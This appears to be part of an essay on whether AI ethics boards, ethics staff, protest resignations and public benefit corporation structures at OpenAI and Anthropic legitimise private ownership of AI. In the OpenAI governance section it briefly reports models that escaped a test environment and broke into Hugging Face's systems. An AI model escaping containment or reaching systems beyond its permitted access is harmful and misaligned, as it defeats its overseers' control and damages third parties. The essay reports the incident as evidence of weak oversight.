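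Each is a limited reform of the same practice and responds to the same injustice. But adopting the algorithm means assuming that the state should keep detaining some people before trial and only needs a better way to choose them. Green argues that the algorithm may even make detention harder to end, because it makes the practice look scientific and lets officials take credit for reform while resisting larger changes. He denies that the alternative is utopian, citing surveys in which 71% of New York State voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and 46% of voters nationally supported ending cash bail, with 24% opposed.

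Campaigners did change their minds. In July 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups signed a statement calling for less pretrial detention without risk assessment tools. According to a later version of Green's paper, the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the tools for years, said in February 2020 that they could "no longer be a part of our solution". This is good evidence that people who knew the subject came to see the reform as a mistake, but weaker evidence that the tools prevented anything. Comparing places that adopted them with places that didn't would be more convincing.

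In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko argues that AI work which preserves the existing order has an opportunity cost: the changes people could have pursued instead. Zajko adds that radical change isn't good in itself and that some of the existing order is worth keeping.

### Algorithmic reformism

Balch applies Wright's scheme to computing as a whole. He criticises *algorithmic reformism*, which means redesigning an algorithm to be fairer or more transparent without questioning the problem it is meant to solve. He argues that this fails because economic power dominates the field. Even freely available software, which looks like a product of voluntary cooperation, depends on that power. Meta and Google maintain or fund two of the main programming libraries for machine learning, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and anyone training a large model with them still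 has to buy or rent expensive hardware.

Balch imagines a food bank that uses an algorithm to share out each day's food. The first version gives almost everyone the smallest possible amount and the rest to the last person in the queue. People taking a symbiotic approach would make the shares fair, explain them and let recipients appeal. Those taking an interstitial approach would involve the food bank's users in the design and ask whether another way of distributing food would reduce hunger more than any algorithm could. Those taking a ruptural approach would ask why people need a food bank, which leads to questions about incomes, the funding of food banks and industrial farming.

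In this example, the food bank can share today's food fairly while its users campaign over incomes, and Balch says the strategies work better in combination. This weakens any simple claim that fixing the algorithm gets in the way of fixing the system.

Balch's categories are less convincing when he applies them to real proposals. He classes algorithmic reformism as symbiotic change, but Wright used that term for changes that extend popular power, and a fairness measure chosen by a company's engineers gives nobody outside the company any power. Balch partly concedes this when he says the field has few institutions of popular power for such reforms to deepen. His ruptural category is also very broad. It includes breaking up the big technology companies, which would leave private owners in charge of the resulting companies, and giving sociologists a leading role in shaping algorithms, which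 is hardly a rupture.

### Four tests

These theories disagree about a good deal, but they suggest some questions that people can put to a particular proposal:

- Does it move the power to make decisions?
- Does it help people organise outside the company's control?
- Does it make a further step towards structural change easier?
- Does it avoid giving more resources or standing to the thing its supporters oppose?

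The first three come mainly from Gorz and Akbar, and the last from Mathiesen and the experience of police reform. The table applies them to four proposals, on the assumption that the aim is common ownership of AI.

| Proposal | Moves decision power | Builds outside organisation | Makes the next step easier | What it adds to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ethics board | No, if it only advises | No | Rarely | Standing |
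| Mandatory outside audit | Yes, if failing can stop a product | Only if affected groups take part | Probably | Standing, if the company passes |
| Elected worker directors | Partly | Yes, if a union organises the vote | Possibly | Standing, and perhaps staff loyalty |
| Public equity stake | Only if the shares carry votes | No | Uncertain | Standing, and perhaps state support |

The ethics board does worst because managers choose its members, can ignore its advice and can close it. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue edited by Green, lists Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind among the companies that set up ethics teams or boards, and describes the charge that these efforts enable ethics washing. A board with a binding veto that managers couldn't remove would do much better on decision power, but companies have little reason to create one voluntarily.

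An audit required by law is harder to judge because its effect depends heavily on who designs it. If the company picks and pays the auditor, and failure leads only to a confidential letter, the company keeps its power. If a regulator can block a product and publish the findings, some power moves to the state. Public officials also learn about the industry by enforcing such a law, and any government that later wanted to run an AI laboratory would need officials with that knowledge. LPE Project's *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform* argues that the same demand can entrench the status quo or help to transform it, depending on who makes it and what other demands come with it. An audit that a union wins as part of a campaign for public ownership may thus do more to transform the system than an identical one that the industry requested.

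Gorz treated workers' control over production as the best example of a non-reformist reform. Giving workers a few elected board seats falls well short of that control, because the other directors can outvote them. Gorz also warned that even workers' control could lose its point if a government simply decreed it and officials ran it. At AI companies, many employees hold shares, so they may vote much as investors would, while contractors who label data might have no vote at all.

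A public equity stake comes closest to changing ownership, but it doesn't clearly pass the tests. Altman's 5% stake would transfer almost no decision-making power. Sanders's 50% stake would transfer a lot, though it wouldn't by itself organise workers or users. It could make full public ownership easier by getting people used to the idea, but it could also lead citizens to want higher profits, as Nolan fears.

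All four proposals add to the company's standing, which suggests that the fourth test is too strict if it works as a veto. Almost any improvement to a company makes it look better, so a veto would rule out nearly every reform except bans and similar removals, and the tests would repeat the strong version of the legitimation objection. It makes more sense to weigh what a reform adds to the company's standing against the power and organisation it gives to others. An advisory board adds standing and gives others almost nothing, while a strong audit law may give them enough to justify the standing it adds.

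Premise 2 is therefore true of some reforms and misleading about others. An advisory ethics board leaves all four arrangements that make up the capitalist structure unchanged. A strong audit law leaves private owners in place but limits what they can do, and a public stake with voting rights takes away part of investors' control.

### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Judging whether a reform makes the next step easier requires a forecast, and such forecasts have a poor record. The Pretrial Justice Institute backed risk assessments for years before deciding they were a mistake. Even in hindsight, people can still argue either that the Factory Law of 1847 gave workers the health and confidence to demand more or that it made factory work tolerable enough to last. People may also be tempted to call a reform non-reformist whenever something larger follows it and reformist whenever nothing does,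 which would make the distinction useless for deciding what to support.

In *Reforming Abolition*, the legal philosopher Daniel Fryer makes a version of this complaint against prison abolitionists. He argues that "non-reformist reform" replaces one elusive term with another, and that people who rely on it end up rejecting measures that would help prisoners now. He also argues that reformers don't need a picture of the perfect society, just as a person can tell that a Basquiat painting is better than a toddler's pasta collage without knowing what a perfect work of art would be. Fryer adds that partly achieving an ideal can be worse than making no attempt. Public ownership of AI may be an example, since a government that owned half of a company might protect its profits without being able to change its purpose.

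Fryer is right that nobody needs an ideal to see that a reform improves on the present. But that comparison doesn't settle the choice between Route A and Route B, because both improve on the present and they lead to different outcomes. Choosing between them requires some view of what is likely to come next, though not an ideal.

Only part of the distinction depends on prediction, which is the best reply to the hindsight problem. People can read a bill to see who will be able to overrule whom, who appoints the auditor, who pays, and whether the company can cancel the arrangement. They can also see whether a campaign has built an organisation that will outlast the vote. What happens next is uncertain, but it is partly up to the reformers, which is why Gorz put so much weight on following up each gain. Gamal, in *What Does Critical Race Theory Teach Us About Non-Reformist Reforms?*, likewise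 treats the idea as a practice that requires close attention to conditions rather than as a formula. *I would build… radical strategies for resisting the harms of reform*, written from an abolitionist standpoint for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, goes further and calls the debates over Mathiesen's categories "in many ways superfluous", because campaigns over any kind of reform give radicals a chance to sharpen their criticism.

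Reformers could also make their forecasts easier to check. Supporters of an audit law could say beforehand that they expect the regulator to publish its findings and block at least one unsafe product within three years, and that they will campaign for something stronger if it doesn't. They might still be wrong about where the law leads, but they would find out sooner than the Pretrial Justice Institute did.

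The legitimation objection also depends on a forecast, because claiming that a reform makes structural change less likely means predicting what people will do after it passes. This is no easier than predicting that the reform will lead to larger ones. A critic who thinks nobody can know in advance which reforms will lead to larger ones can't also be confident that a particular reform will prevent them.

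## Critics and ethics staff who work with AI companies

People judge a company's ethics programme partly by who works on it. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that AI companies now employ well-known philosophers, including Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. Altman has claimed that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. Premise 3 should be most likely to hold for these companies, because they can point to people whom others already trust.

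Even if critics and ethics staff lend credibility to an AI company, they would legitimise capitalism only if that credibility extended to private ownership in general. Nearly all the research on ethics staff covers only the company.

### What happens to criticism inside a company

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had worked on ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, and attended the meetings and workshops where such staff share their experiences. Their paper, *Owning Ethics*, calls these staff "ethics owners", because in corporate slang someone who is responsible for a project "owns" it.

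Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. When a scandal breaks and critics attack the company, it appoints somebody to deal with the problem. That person has to turn the criticism into something colleagues can use. One interviewee, for example, had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out troublesome corporate customers.

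Ethics staff's colleagues will only use what fits the way they already work. A senior research manager said that people ignore any process that slows them down without adding value, "because they don't have to". So a complaint about the company's purpose tends to become a checklist, a training module or software that measures bias.

Metcalf and colleagues identify three beliefs that guide this conversion: that talented engineers are the best judges of the harm their products might do, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can afford to do. The interviewees often saw the difficulty themselves. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot, and an engineer admitted that the appearance of effort sometimes matters more than results.

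The researchers infer from this that ethics work may confirm the beliefs it was meant to question, and that a completed checklist may leave people thinking that ethics "has been done". This is the narrowing described earlier, but inside the company. They add that it was too early to know whether the new roles would make companies more ethical. Because they interviewed staff, not customers or voters, they can explain how a company processes criticism but not whether outsiders think better of the company afterwards.

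One of their observations counts against premise 3. Companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch, so an ethics owner's greatest success may earn the company no credit. The blog posts and white papers that might earn some credit may have changed nothing. Metcalf and colleagues regard this secrecy as a problem, because companies copy each other's responses to public disasters and cannot learn from each other's quiet successes. But it also means that someone who wants to prevent harm without improving the company's image can do so by stopping bad products and declining to give keynote speeches.

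### Ethics as something to trade

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), an anthology about the funding of AI ethics, treats ethics as a kind of capital that companies and universities exchange. Companies give academics grants, conference sponsorship and jobs in return for research, advice and the use of their good names. A paper on algorithmic bias can help its author win an industry grant. The university then counts the grant as evidence of its "impact", and the company can cite the partnership as evidence that it takes bias seriously.

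The editors argue that ethics is valuable to a company only while it has little effect on the company's business, and that researchers lose job offers and status once their work threatens the business model. They conclude that ethics can do less ethical work the more it circulates as a commodity.

The trade is well documented. The editors trace how a field that grew out of complaints about biased algorithms came to accept industry sponsorship for its main conference. Two contributors, Corinne Cath and Os Keyes, describe their discomfort as doctoral students in a field where companies fund scholarships and joint projects. The editors also admit that their own book grew out of a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from an academy of social scientists, and that they had noticed AI ethics was "eminently fundable".

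The editors infer this limit mainly from a single case, Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. They also concede that industry has funded a great deal of good independent research. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies fund only harmless work, unless they misjudge the work they fund or benefit from being seen to tolerate criticism.

Some philosophers want the trade to be more visible. Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter in which more than 150 signatories ask philosophy journals to make authors disclose their ties to the AI industry. Disclosure would weaken endorsements by letting readers discount praise from people with a financial interest. But it would leave the trade in place and might make it more respectable.

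### "Sell-outs" and ethics bashing

The philosopher Mich Ciurria is much harsher in *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, an essay published by Biopolitical Philosophy in August 2026. Ciurria calls philosophers who serve the rich and powerful "sell-outs" and argues that AI companies usually hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest projects. Ethicists who draw attention to major risks, Ciurria says, "are simply fired". Ciurria recommends sabotage instead, like that of the workers who wrecked factories during the Industrial Revolution.

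A company has no reason to fire an ethicist who approves whatever it does. Ciurria's two claims can both be true if companies want compliant ethicists but sometimes hire people who aren't compliant. In that case, some of the people who take these jobs are not sell-outs. Gebru, the essay's only detailed example of an AI ethicist, plainly wasn't a sell-out.

Ciurria quotes a more useful definition of ethics washing from Lisa Herzog and colleagues, who discuss industry-funded ethics research in Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding*. For them, ethics washing happens when a researcher's conclusions will not significantly affect whether anyone adopts the technology. This definition concerns the ethicist's power to change what the company does by saying no, rather than the ethicist's motives, which outsiders can only guess at.

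Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is increasing but thinks many critics have overreacted. Bietti uses "ethics bashing" to mean trivialising moral philosophy by equating it with ethics boards and corporate self-regulation. It rests on three misunderstandings: that ethics is only a cover for bad behaviour, that it competes with political representation and organising, and that it is an academic pastime with no practical use. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare and question policies, including the policy of setting up ethics boards.

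Opponents of capitalism need moral philosophy too, because premise 5, that structural change would be better, is partly a moral judgement. But Bietti's defence of moral philosophy is not a defence of the job of company ethicist. A philosopher could reason flawlessly in that job and still serve mainly to improve the company's image.

Critics can also deceive themselves. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticising AI easily becomes a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values AI systems embody. Refusing to work with a company may keep a philosopher's conscience clear without helping anyone else.

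### The AI ethicist's dilemma

In 2021 the philosophers Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher analysed the choice that such people face, which they called the *AI ethicist's dilemma*. It arises when the most effective way for an ethicist to draw attention to a problem also makes the problem harder to solve. Someone who writes a book about the dangers of Amazon will probably sell more copies through Amazon, which will take a share of each sale. Someone who fears large language models may have most influence over them by taking a job at OpenAI.

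The analysis assumes that the ethicist cares more about the cause than about personal success and feels some duty to act. It also assumes that the problem is structural, so that correcting or closing one company would not solve it. This second assumption is close to premise 1, so the dilemma takes for granted part of what the legitimation objection has to prove. An ethicist who thinks most of the harm comes from faults a company could fix can take the job with fewer worries.

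Working within the system means joining the companies, taking their money or relying on their platforms. It brings ethicists close to people with the power to change things, but risks making them complicit. Sætra and his co-authors describe two ways it also improves a company's image. An ethicist who joins signals that the company isn't too bad to work with. If the ethicist then criticises the company in public, the company appears open-minded and the criticism loses some of its force. The second effect is more troubling because even honest criticism makes the company look better.

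Some ethicists refuse ties to AI companies and seek change through politics, law, education or civil society. People with power may ignore them or dismiss them as cranks. Full independence is also hard, because the same companies fund university research and run the networks academics use to publicise it.

The authors consult three ethical theories:

- Virtue ethics asks what a person of courage, honesty and integrity would do. It counts against condemning a company while depending on it, partly because an ethicist who looks like a hypocrite loses the audience's trust.
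- Duty-based ethics asks whether everyone could follow the same rule. If every ethicist allied with the big technology companies, the companies would grow more powerful and the problems would remain, so the rule would defeat its own purpose.
- Consequentialism judges an action by its results. It can approve of working within, but only after counting the long-term harm of making the company stronger.

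All three favour serious effort outside the companies. The authors still recommend combining the two strategies because each has benefits the other lacks, but they put more weight on political action and regulation. They compare ethicists inside companies to the social democrats whom Marxists accused of pacifying the working class, which makes this a new version of the dispute between Bernstein and Luxemburg.

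The duty-based argument proves less than it seems to. If every ethicist worked outside AI companies, nobody inside could stop a bad product or warn the public about one. But a rule that some ethicists should work inside and others outside is not self-defeating, and it is close to the paper's recommendation.

Their outside strategy is also less radical than it sounds, because it leads mainly to stronger government regulation. An ethicist who turns down a job at Google to campaign for an audit law avoids one kind of complicity, but the law is still a reform, so the legitimation objection applies to it too.

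The three philosophers returned to the subject in 2023, calling it a problem of "dirty hands", the traditional name for cases where doing good seems to require doing something wrong. They suggested that ethicists with ties to a company imagine reporting a harm internally and then making it public, and ask whether the company would resist, do nothing or punish them. This exercise resembles the test implied by Herzog's definition, and a person can try it before accepting an offer.

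In *To Post or Not to Post*, Sætra (2025) applies the dilemma to his own use of X, Elon Musk's social network. He kept using the platform until mid-2024, well after writing about the dilemma, and he calls himself a hypocrite for it. The paper proposes "action AI ethics", in which ethicists accept an obligation to act on what they find, though Sætra thinks nobody can impose this obligation on anyone else.

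The paper also addresses the excuse that one person's participation makes no difference. Drawing on the philosopher Christopher Kutz, Sætra argues that people share responsibility for the harm done by a group they support, even if their own contribution is tiny. This is an argument about complicity, and it gives no reason to think that one more account on X, or one more ethicist at Google, changes what the public believes.

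Sætra treats the choice between engaging and leaving as a factual question that nobody can answer with certainty in advance. He left X, while Evgeny Morozov, a prominent critic of Silicon Valley, was still sharing anti-capitalist articles there when Sætra wrote. Sætra trusts collective action more than individual gestures. He wants critics to leave together and help build alternatives, with tenured academics leading the more controversial campaigns so that junior colleagues don't suffer the consequences. If he is right, a coordinated refusal to work with a company could damage the company's reputation, while one ethicist's refusal will usually go unnoticed.

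### Timnit Gebru and Google

Gebru, a computer scientist, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team when she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. It covered the models' energy use, the biases they learn from their training data and their potential to spread disinformation. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She objected, and her employment ended in December 2020. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, in February 2021, and the paper appeared in March. Google had stepped in before publication, to control what its own researchers could publish. Ciurria's essay mistakenly has Gebru losing her job after the paper was published.

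The case supports the critics' claim that ethics staff have little power. Google accepted a well-known critic until her work questioned a technology central to its business, which is what Phan and colleagues would predict. The case also fits a wider pattern. *How can we know if you are serious* (2025), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, describes technology companies that set up ethics offices, advertised them as proof of good behaviour and later closed them. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside ethics council nine days after setting it up.

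The case supports the critics much less on legitimation. Gebru's presence may well have made Google look better for a while, but her departure made it look worse, and far more people probably heard about the departure. A company that hires a credible critic gains reputation while the two sides get along, but it can lose more than it gained if they fall out. The simple form of Premise 3 predicts only the gain.

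Gebru went on to found an independent research institute and argue that AI ethics research should be separate from the big technology companies. Her experience is evidence for working outside these companies, but some of her authority on the subject comes from having worked inside one. Her career fits the combination of inside and outside work that Sætra and his co-authors recommend, although she did one after the other and Google forced the change.

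The damage seems to have been limited to Google. People usually concluded that AI ethics needs independent funding, which is a reform, rather than that Google should have different owners. Gebru's is also a single case, and it became famous because it ended badly. If an ethicist at another company quietly persuaded managers to cancel a dangerous product, the public would be unlikely to hear about it, so Gebru's case cannot show how often working within a company succeeds.

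### OpenAI and the word "ethics"

OpenAI rarely mentions ethics, although an AI company that wants a better reputation ought to mention it often if ethics is a valuable commodity. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title, at Uber, had included the word. In 2024 the articles used "ethics" and its variants 7 times, and "safe" and its variants 687 times.

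OpenAI's research publications used the vocabulary more often, in 31 of 180 cases. Two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. This may be a small sign of outside influence, although academic readers expect such language anyway.

The researchers conclude that there was significant ethics washing. Their evidence doesn't support this well, because ethics washing means displaying ethical commitments, and their main finding is that OpenAI seldom used the word "ethics". They counted words but did not compare them with the company's conduct. The yearly figures are also raw totals, which would rise if OpenAI published more.

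A more plausible reading is that "safety" now gives OpenAI much of the reputational benefit that "ethics" might have given it. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word "ethics". The researchers argue that talk of safety favours technical staff and specialists in risk and compliance and marginalises social scientists and affected communities, which would be another case of narrowing. The wording also suggests that a company like OpenAI now gets more of its credibility from safety researchers than from ethicists.

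### Whether leaving withdraws credibility

Several safety researchers have resigned publicly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that she had resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

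A public resignation can take credibility away from a company more effectively than outside criticism can. The person who resigns knows how the company works and has usually given up a large salary, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as ignorance or self-interest. Someone who leaves without explanation takes away very little credibility, because outsiders will probably assume they found a better job. Leaving also reverses a critic's absorption into the company, unless a contract keeps them quiet.

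But the credibility may move to another company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which helped Anthropic present itself as the company for people who take safety seriously. OpenAI may have lost legitimacy without any loss of legitimacy for privately owned AI development as a whole.

Researchers who resign in protest can even help the company they criticise. Phan and colleagues mention "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that draws on exaggerated claims about a technology and adds to them. A researcher who quits because AI is becoming dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is becoming powerful. Someone else then has to take over the researcher's work, and if the most critical people leave first, the safety team may become more compliant while keeping its name and its place on the company's website.

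Whether a critic legitimises the capitalist structures around AI companies depends largely on the reason they give for their criticism. Leike complained that OpenAI was doing its job badly, which is a performance challenge in the terms used earlier and implies that a more careful private company could do it well. Hitzig's complaint went further because it concerned how OpenAI makes money. Neither complaint was an objection to private ownership of AI companies.

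Researchers could test these predictions about what audiences conclude by showing people resignation letters that differ only in whether they blame the chief executive, the business model or private ownership. They could then ask the readers what they think of the company, its rivals and public ownership. If only the letter blaming private ownership changed people's views on ownership, then researchers who resign from AI companies in the hope of structural change would need to say publicly that ownership was the reason.

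## Public benefit corporations, trusts and stakeholder boards

An AI company can lose credibility when an ethicist resigns, but its legal structure remains. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and both have given a separate body the power to choose directors. If premise 3 is right, such arrangements make people more willing to leave AI under private control. Whether the companies deserve that trust depends largely on who can make them do something that costs investors money.

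### What directors must do and who can make them

Delaware, where most large American companies register, introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

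The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these three. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and avoid a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board must decide whether to delay a new model for three months of safety tests, at a cost of $1 billion in sales. Sensible people could defend either choice, so the directors would satisfy the law either way. An ordinary company's directors could often justify the delay too, by pointing to the lawsuits it might prevent.

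The difference is clearer when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that doubt. The form gives directors more freedom to put the public first, but it seldom requires them to.

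Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. Together, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, they would have needed $10 billion of its shares. A listing would cut the requirement to $2 million. But shareholders rarely have reason to sue directors for favouring profit, and the directors owe no duty under these rules to a user harmed by a chatbot or a family living beside a data centre.

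A director who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless there was a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. The company can therefore excuse its directors from paying damages. It must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

Shareholders also keep most of the powers they have in an ordinary company. They elect the directors and own the profits, and holders of a majority of the shares can vote to drop the public benefit if the board agrees. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it, CNBC reported in 2025. Adopting this form alone leaves private ownership, production for profit, investor control and competition unchanged.

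### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI's structure is more complex than the basic form. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares after the change. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

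The Foundation owns 26% of the Group but controls it through a special class of stock, which lets it appoint every director and replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the balance that Delaware law asks for. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the Group's mission or control.

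California could demand these conditions because its attorney general supervises charitable assets and OpenAI's nonprofit held some. The state would have had no such authority over a start-up founded as a public benefit corporation. The most demanding parts of OpenAI's structure therefore came from outside regulation and its history as a charity.

The people responsible for applying the conditions may not be independent enough to do so. The two boards are nearly identical. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits on the Foundation's board alone, and the agreement required a second such director by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by nonprofit lawyers and advocates, said in a September review that OpenAI had not yet named one and that two directors appointed in July had joined both boards. The Foundation also gains when the Group's shares rise, and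 it will receive significant extra stock if their price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier failures, and found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the Group. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is good evidence of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that directors put profit first, because they could have missed the danger through carelessness.

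OpenAI's structure may change again. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put off its initial public offering, probably until 2027. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure hurt OpenAI's share price, it wouldn't be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### Anthropic after its IPO

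Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes how votes are divided among several groups.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly control a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. People who bought ordinary shares in the IPO get one vote per share, but even together they could not outvote the founders. The business partners who invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares, and employees vote only on a few matters.

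Outside investors have therefore lost much of the control they would have in an ordinary company. They can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, and Anthropic still has to make money and compete. The power investors lost has gone to the founders and the trustees, not to workers, users or the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trustees choose their own successors.

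It is less clear who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a safeguard that would let a supermajority of stockholders overrule it, with the required share rising as the technology grew more powerful. In the company's pre-IPO certificate, loops found no such mechanism and supposed that it was in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is correct, the trust protects the mission better from outside investors than from the people running the company.

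| | Basic public benefit corporation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | Shareholders | OpenAI Foundation | The trust chooses most, the founders can decide the rest |
| What directors weigh | Profit, people affected and the stated benefit | The same, but only the mission on safety and security | Profit, people affected and the stated benefit |
| Who can enforce this in court | Larger shareholders | Larger shareholders, and California under its agreement | Larger shareholders |
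| Who can undo the arrangement | The board and a majority of shares | The Foundation must consent | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's previous structure also put a nonprofit board in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Investors, including Microsoft, objected, and employees threatened to resign. Altman returned within about a week, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

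The board had the legal right to do what it did, but OpenAI couldn't operate without its investors' money and its employees' work. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that the board never gave a clear and persuasive reason, so its decision looked arbitrary to the people whose support it needed.

The corporate governance scholar Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons from the episode in the *Harvard Business Review*, which Board Agenda summarised:

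- A company that is serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives.
- Even inventive structures struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way it wears a social purpose down.
- Independent directors are not enough, because directors also need some incentive to pursue the social goal.
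- Private governance will work best if safety can be made profitable.
- Boards need people who see AI's risks differently from its developers.

Tallarita concluded that company structures might help for a while, but that only governments could handle catastrophic risks.

The episode is strong evidence that a board's formal power can collapse when investors and staff oppose it. It is weaker evidence that profit overrides safety, because an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and the board had not asked anyone to choose between a safe product and a profitable one. The episode also counts somewhat against premise 3, because the failure was public and at least one prominent expert responded by calling for more government control rather than trusting the company more.

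### Whether promises to stakeholders delay regulation

Tallarita and another legal scholar, Lucian Bebchuk, had already made a broader argument in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies had signed a statement promising to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that executives had little incentive to keep this promise, because their pay and jobs depended mainly on shareholders. They contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign, and only one of the 48 that replied said its board had.

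They thought such promises could be harmful as well as ineffective. An executive who answers to everyone is hard to hold to account, since almost any decision benefits somebody. And if legislators and voters expect companies to protect stakeholders voluntarily, they will push less hard for laws that would actually do so.

The second of these claims resembles premises 3 and 4, but it concerns companies delaying regulation, which is itself a reform. It is hard to extend to ownership, because a critic who thinks that regulation helps preserve private ownership ought to welcome the delay. An unregulated industry will probably have more scandals and lose more support. The critic can say that promises delay regulation or that regulation delays structural change, but can't simply count both as harms of the same promise.

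De Brún and Satija, in *Big Tech's Big Lie*, apply the claim about delay to AI, calling the public benefit corporation the technology industry's latest attempt to evade effective regulation by presenting itself as good. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls AI companies' use of the form "wildly successful" ethics washing. Marquis cites goals too vague to rule anything out, companies' freedom not to publish their reports, and the conduct of xAI, which built a polluting supercomputer near a mainly Black neighbourhood of Memphis and released a chatbot that praised Hitler.

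OpenAI uses its legal form to improve its reputation, describing its structure as the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". But the charge that this works requires evidence that regulators or voters held back because of it, and Marquis gives none. In the same essay, Marquis blames the lack of federal oversight on the Trump administration's pro-growth policy, which would explain it even if no AI company had ever become a benefit corporation.

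Lobbying is another possible cause. Strine's *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) describes technology companies that profess ethical commitments while working behind the scenes to weaken regulation. A company that can persuade a few legislators to abandon a bill doesn't need the public to think well of it. Some regulation has also passed despite the companies' missions. California's AI safety law, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks the safety framework it published to comply. The promises may still have weakened or delayed such laws, and experiments on crowding out are more direct evidence of whether they did than the history of a few companies.

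### Tighter duties and real transfers of power

Marquis would keep the public benefit corporation but have AI companies write specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and tie bonuses to those goals. An ethics officer would have the authority to halt products, and independent auditors would check detailed public annual reports. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to set up a board-level safety committee. Delaware already allows a company to promise public reports and outside certification in its certificate of incorporation, so legislators could make some of these options mandatory without creating a new corporate form.

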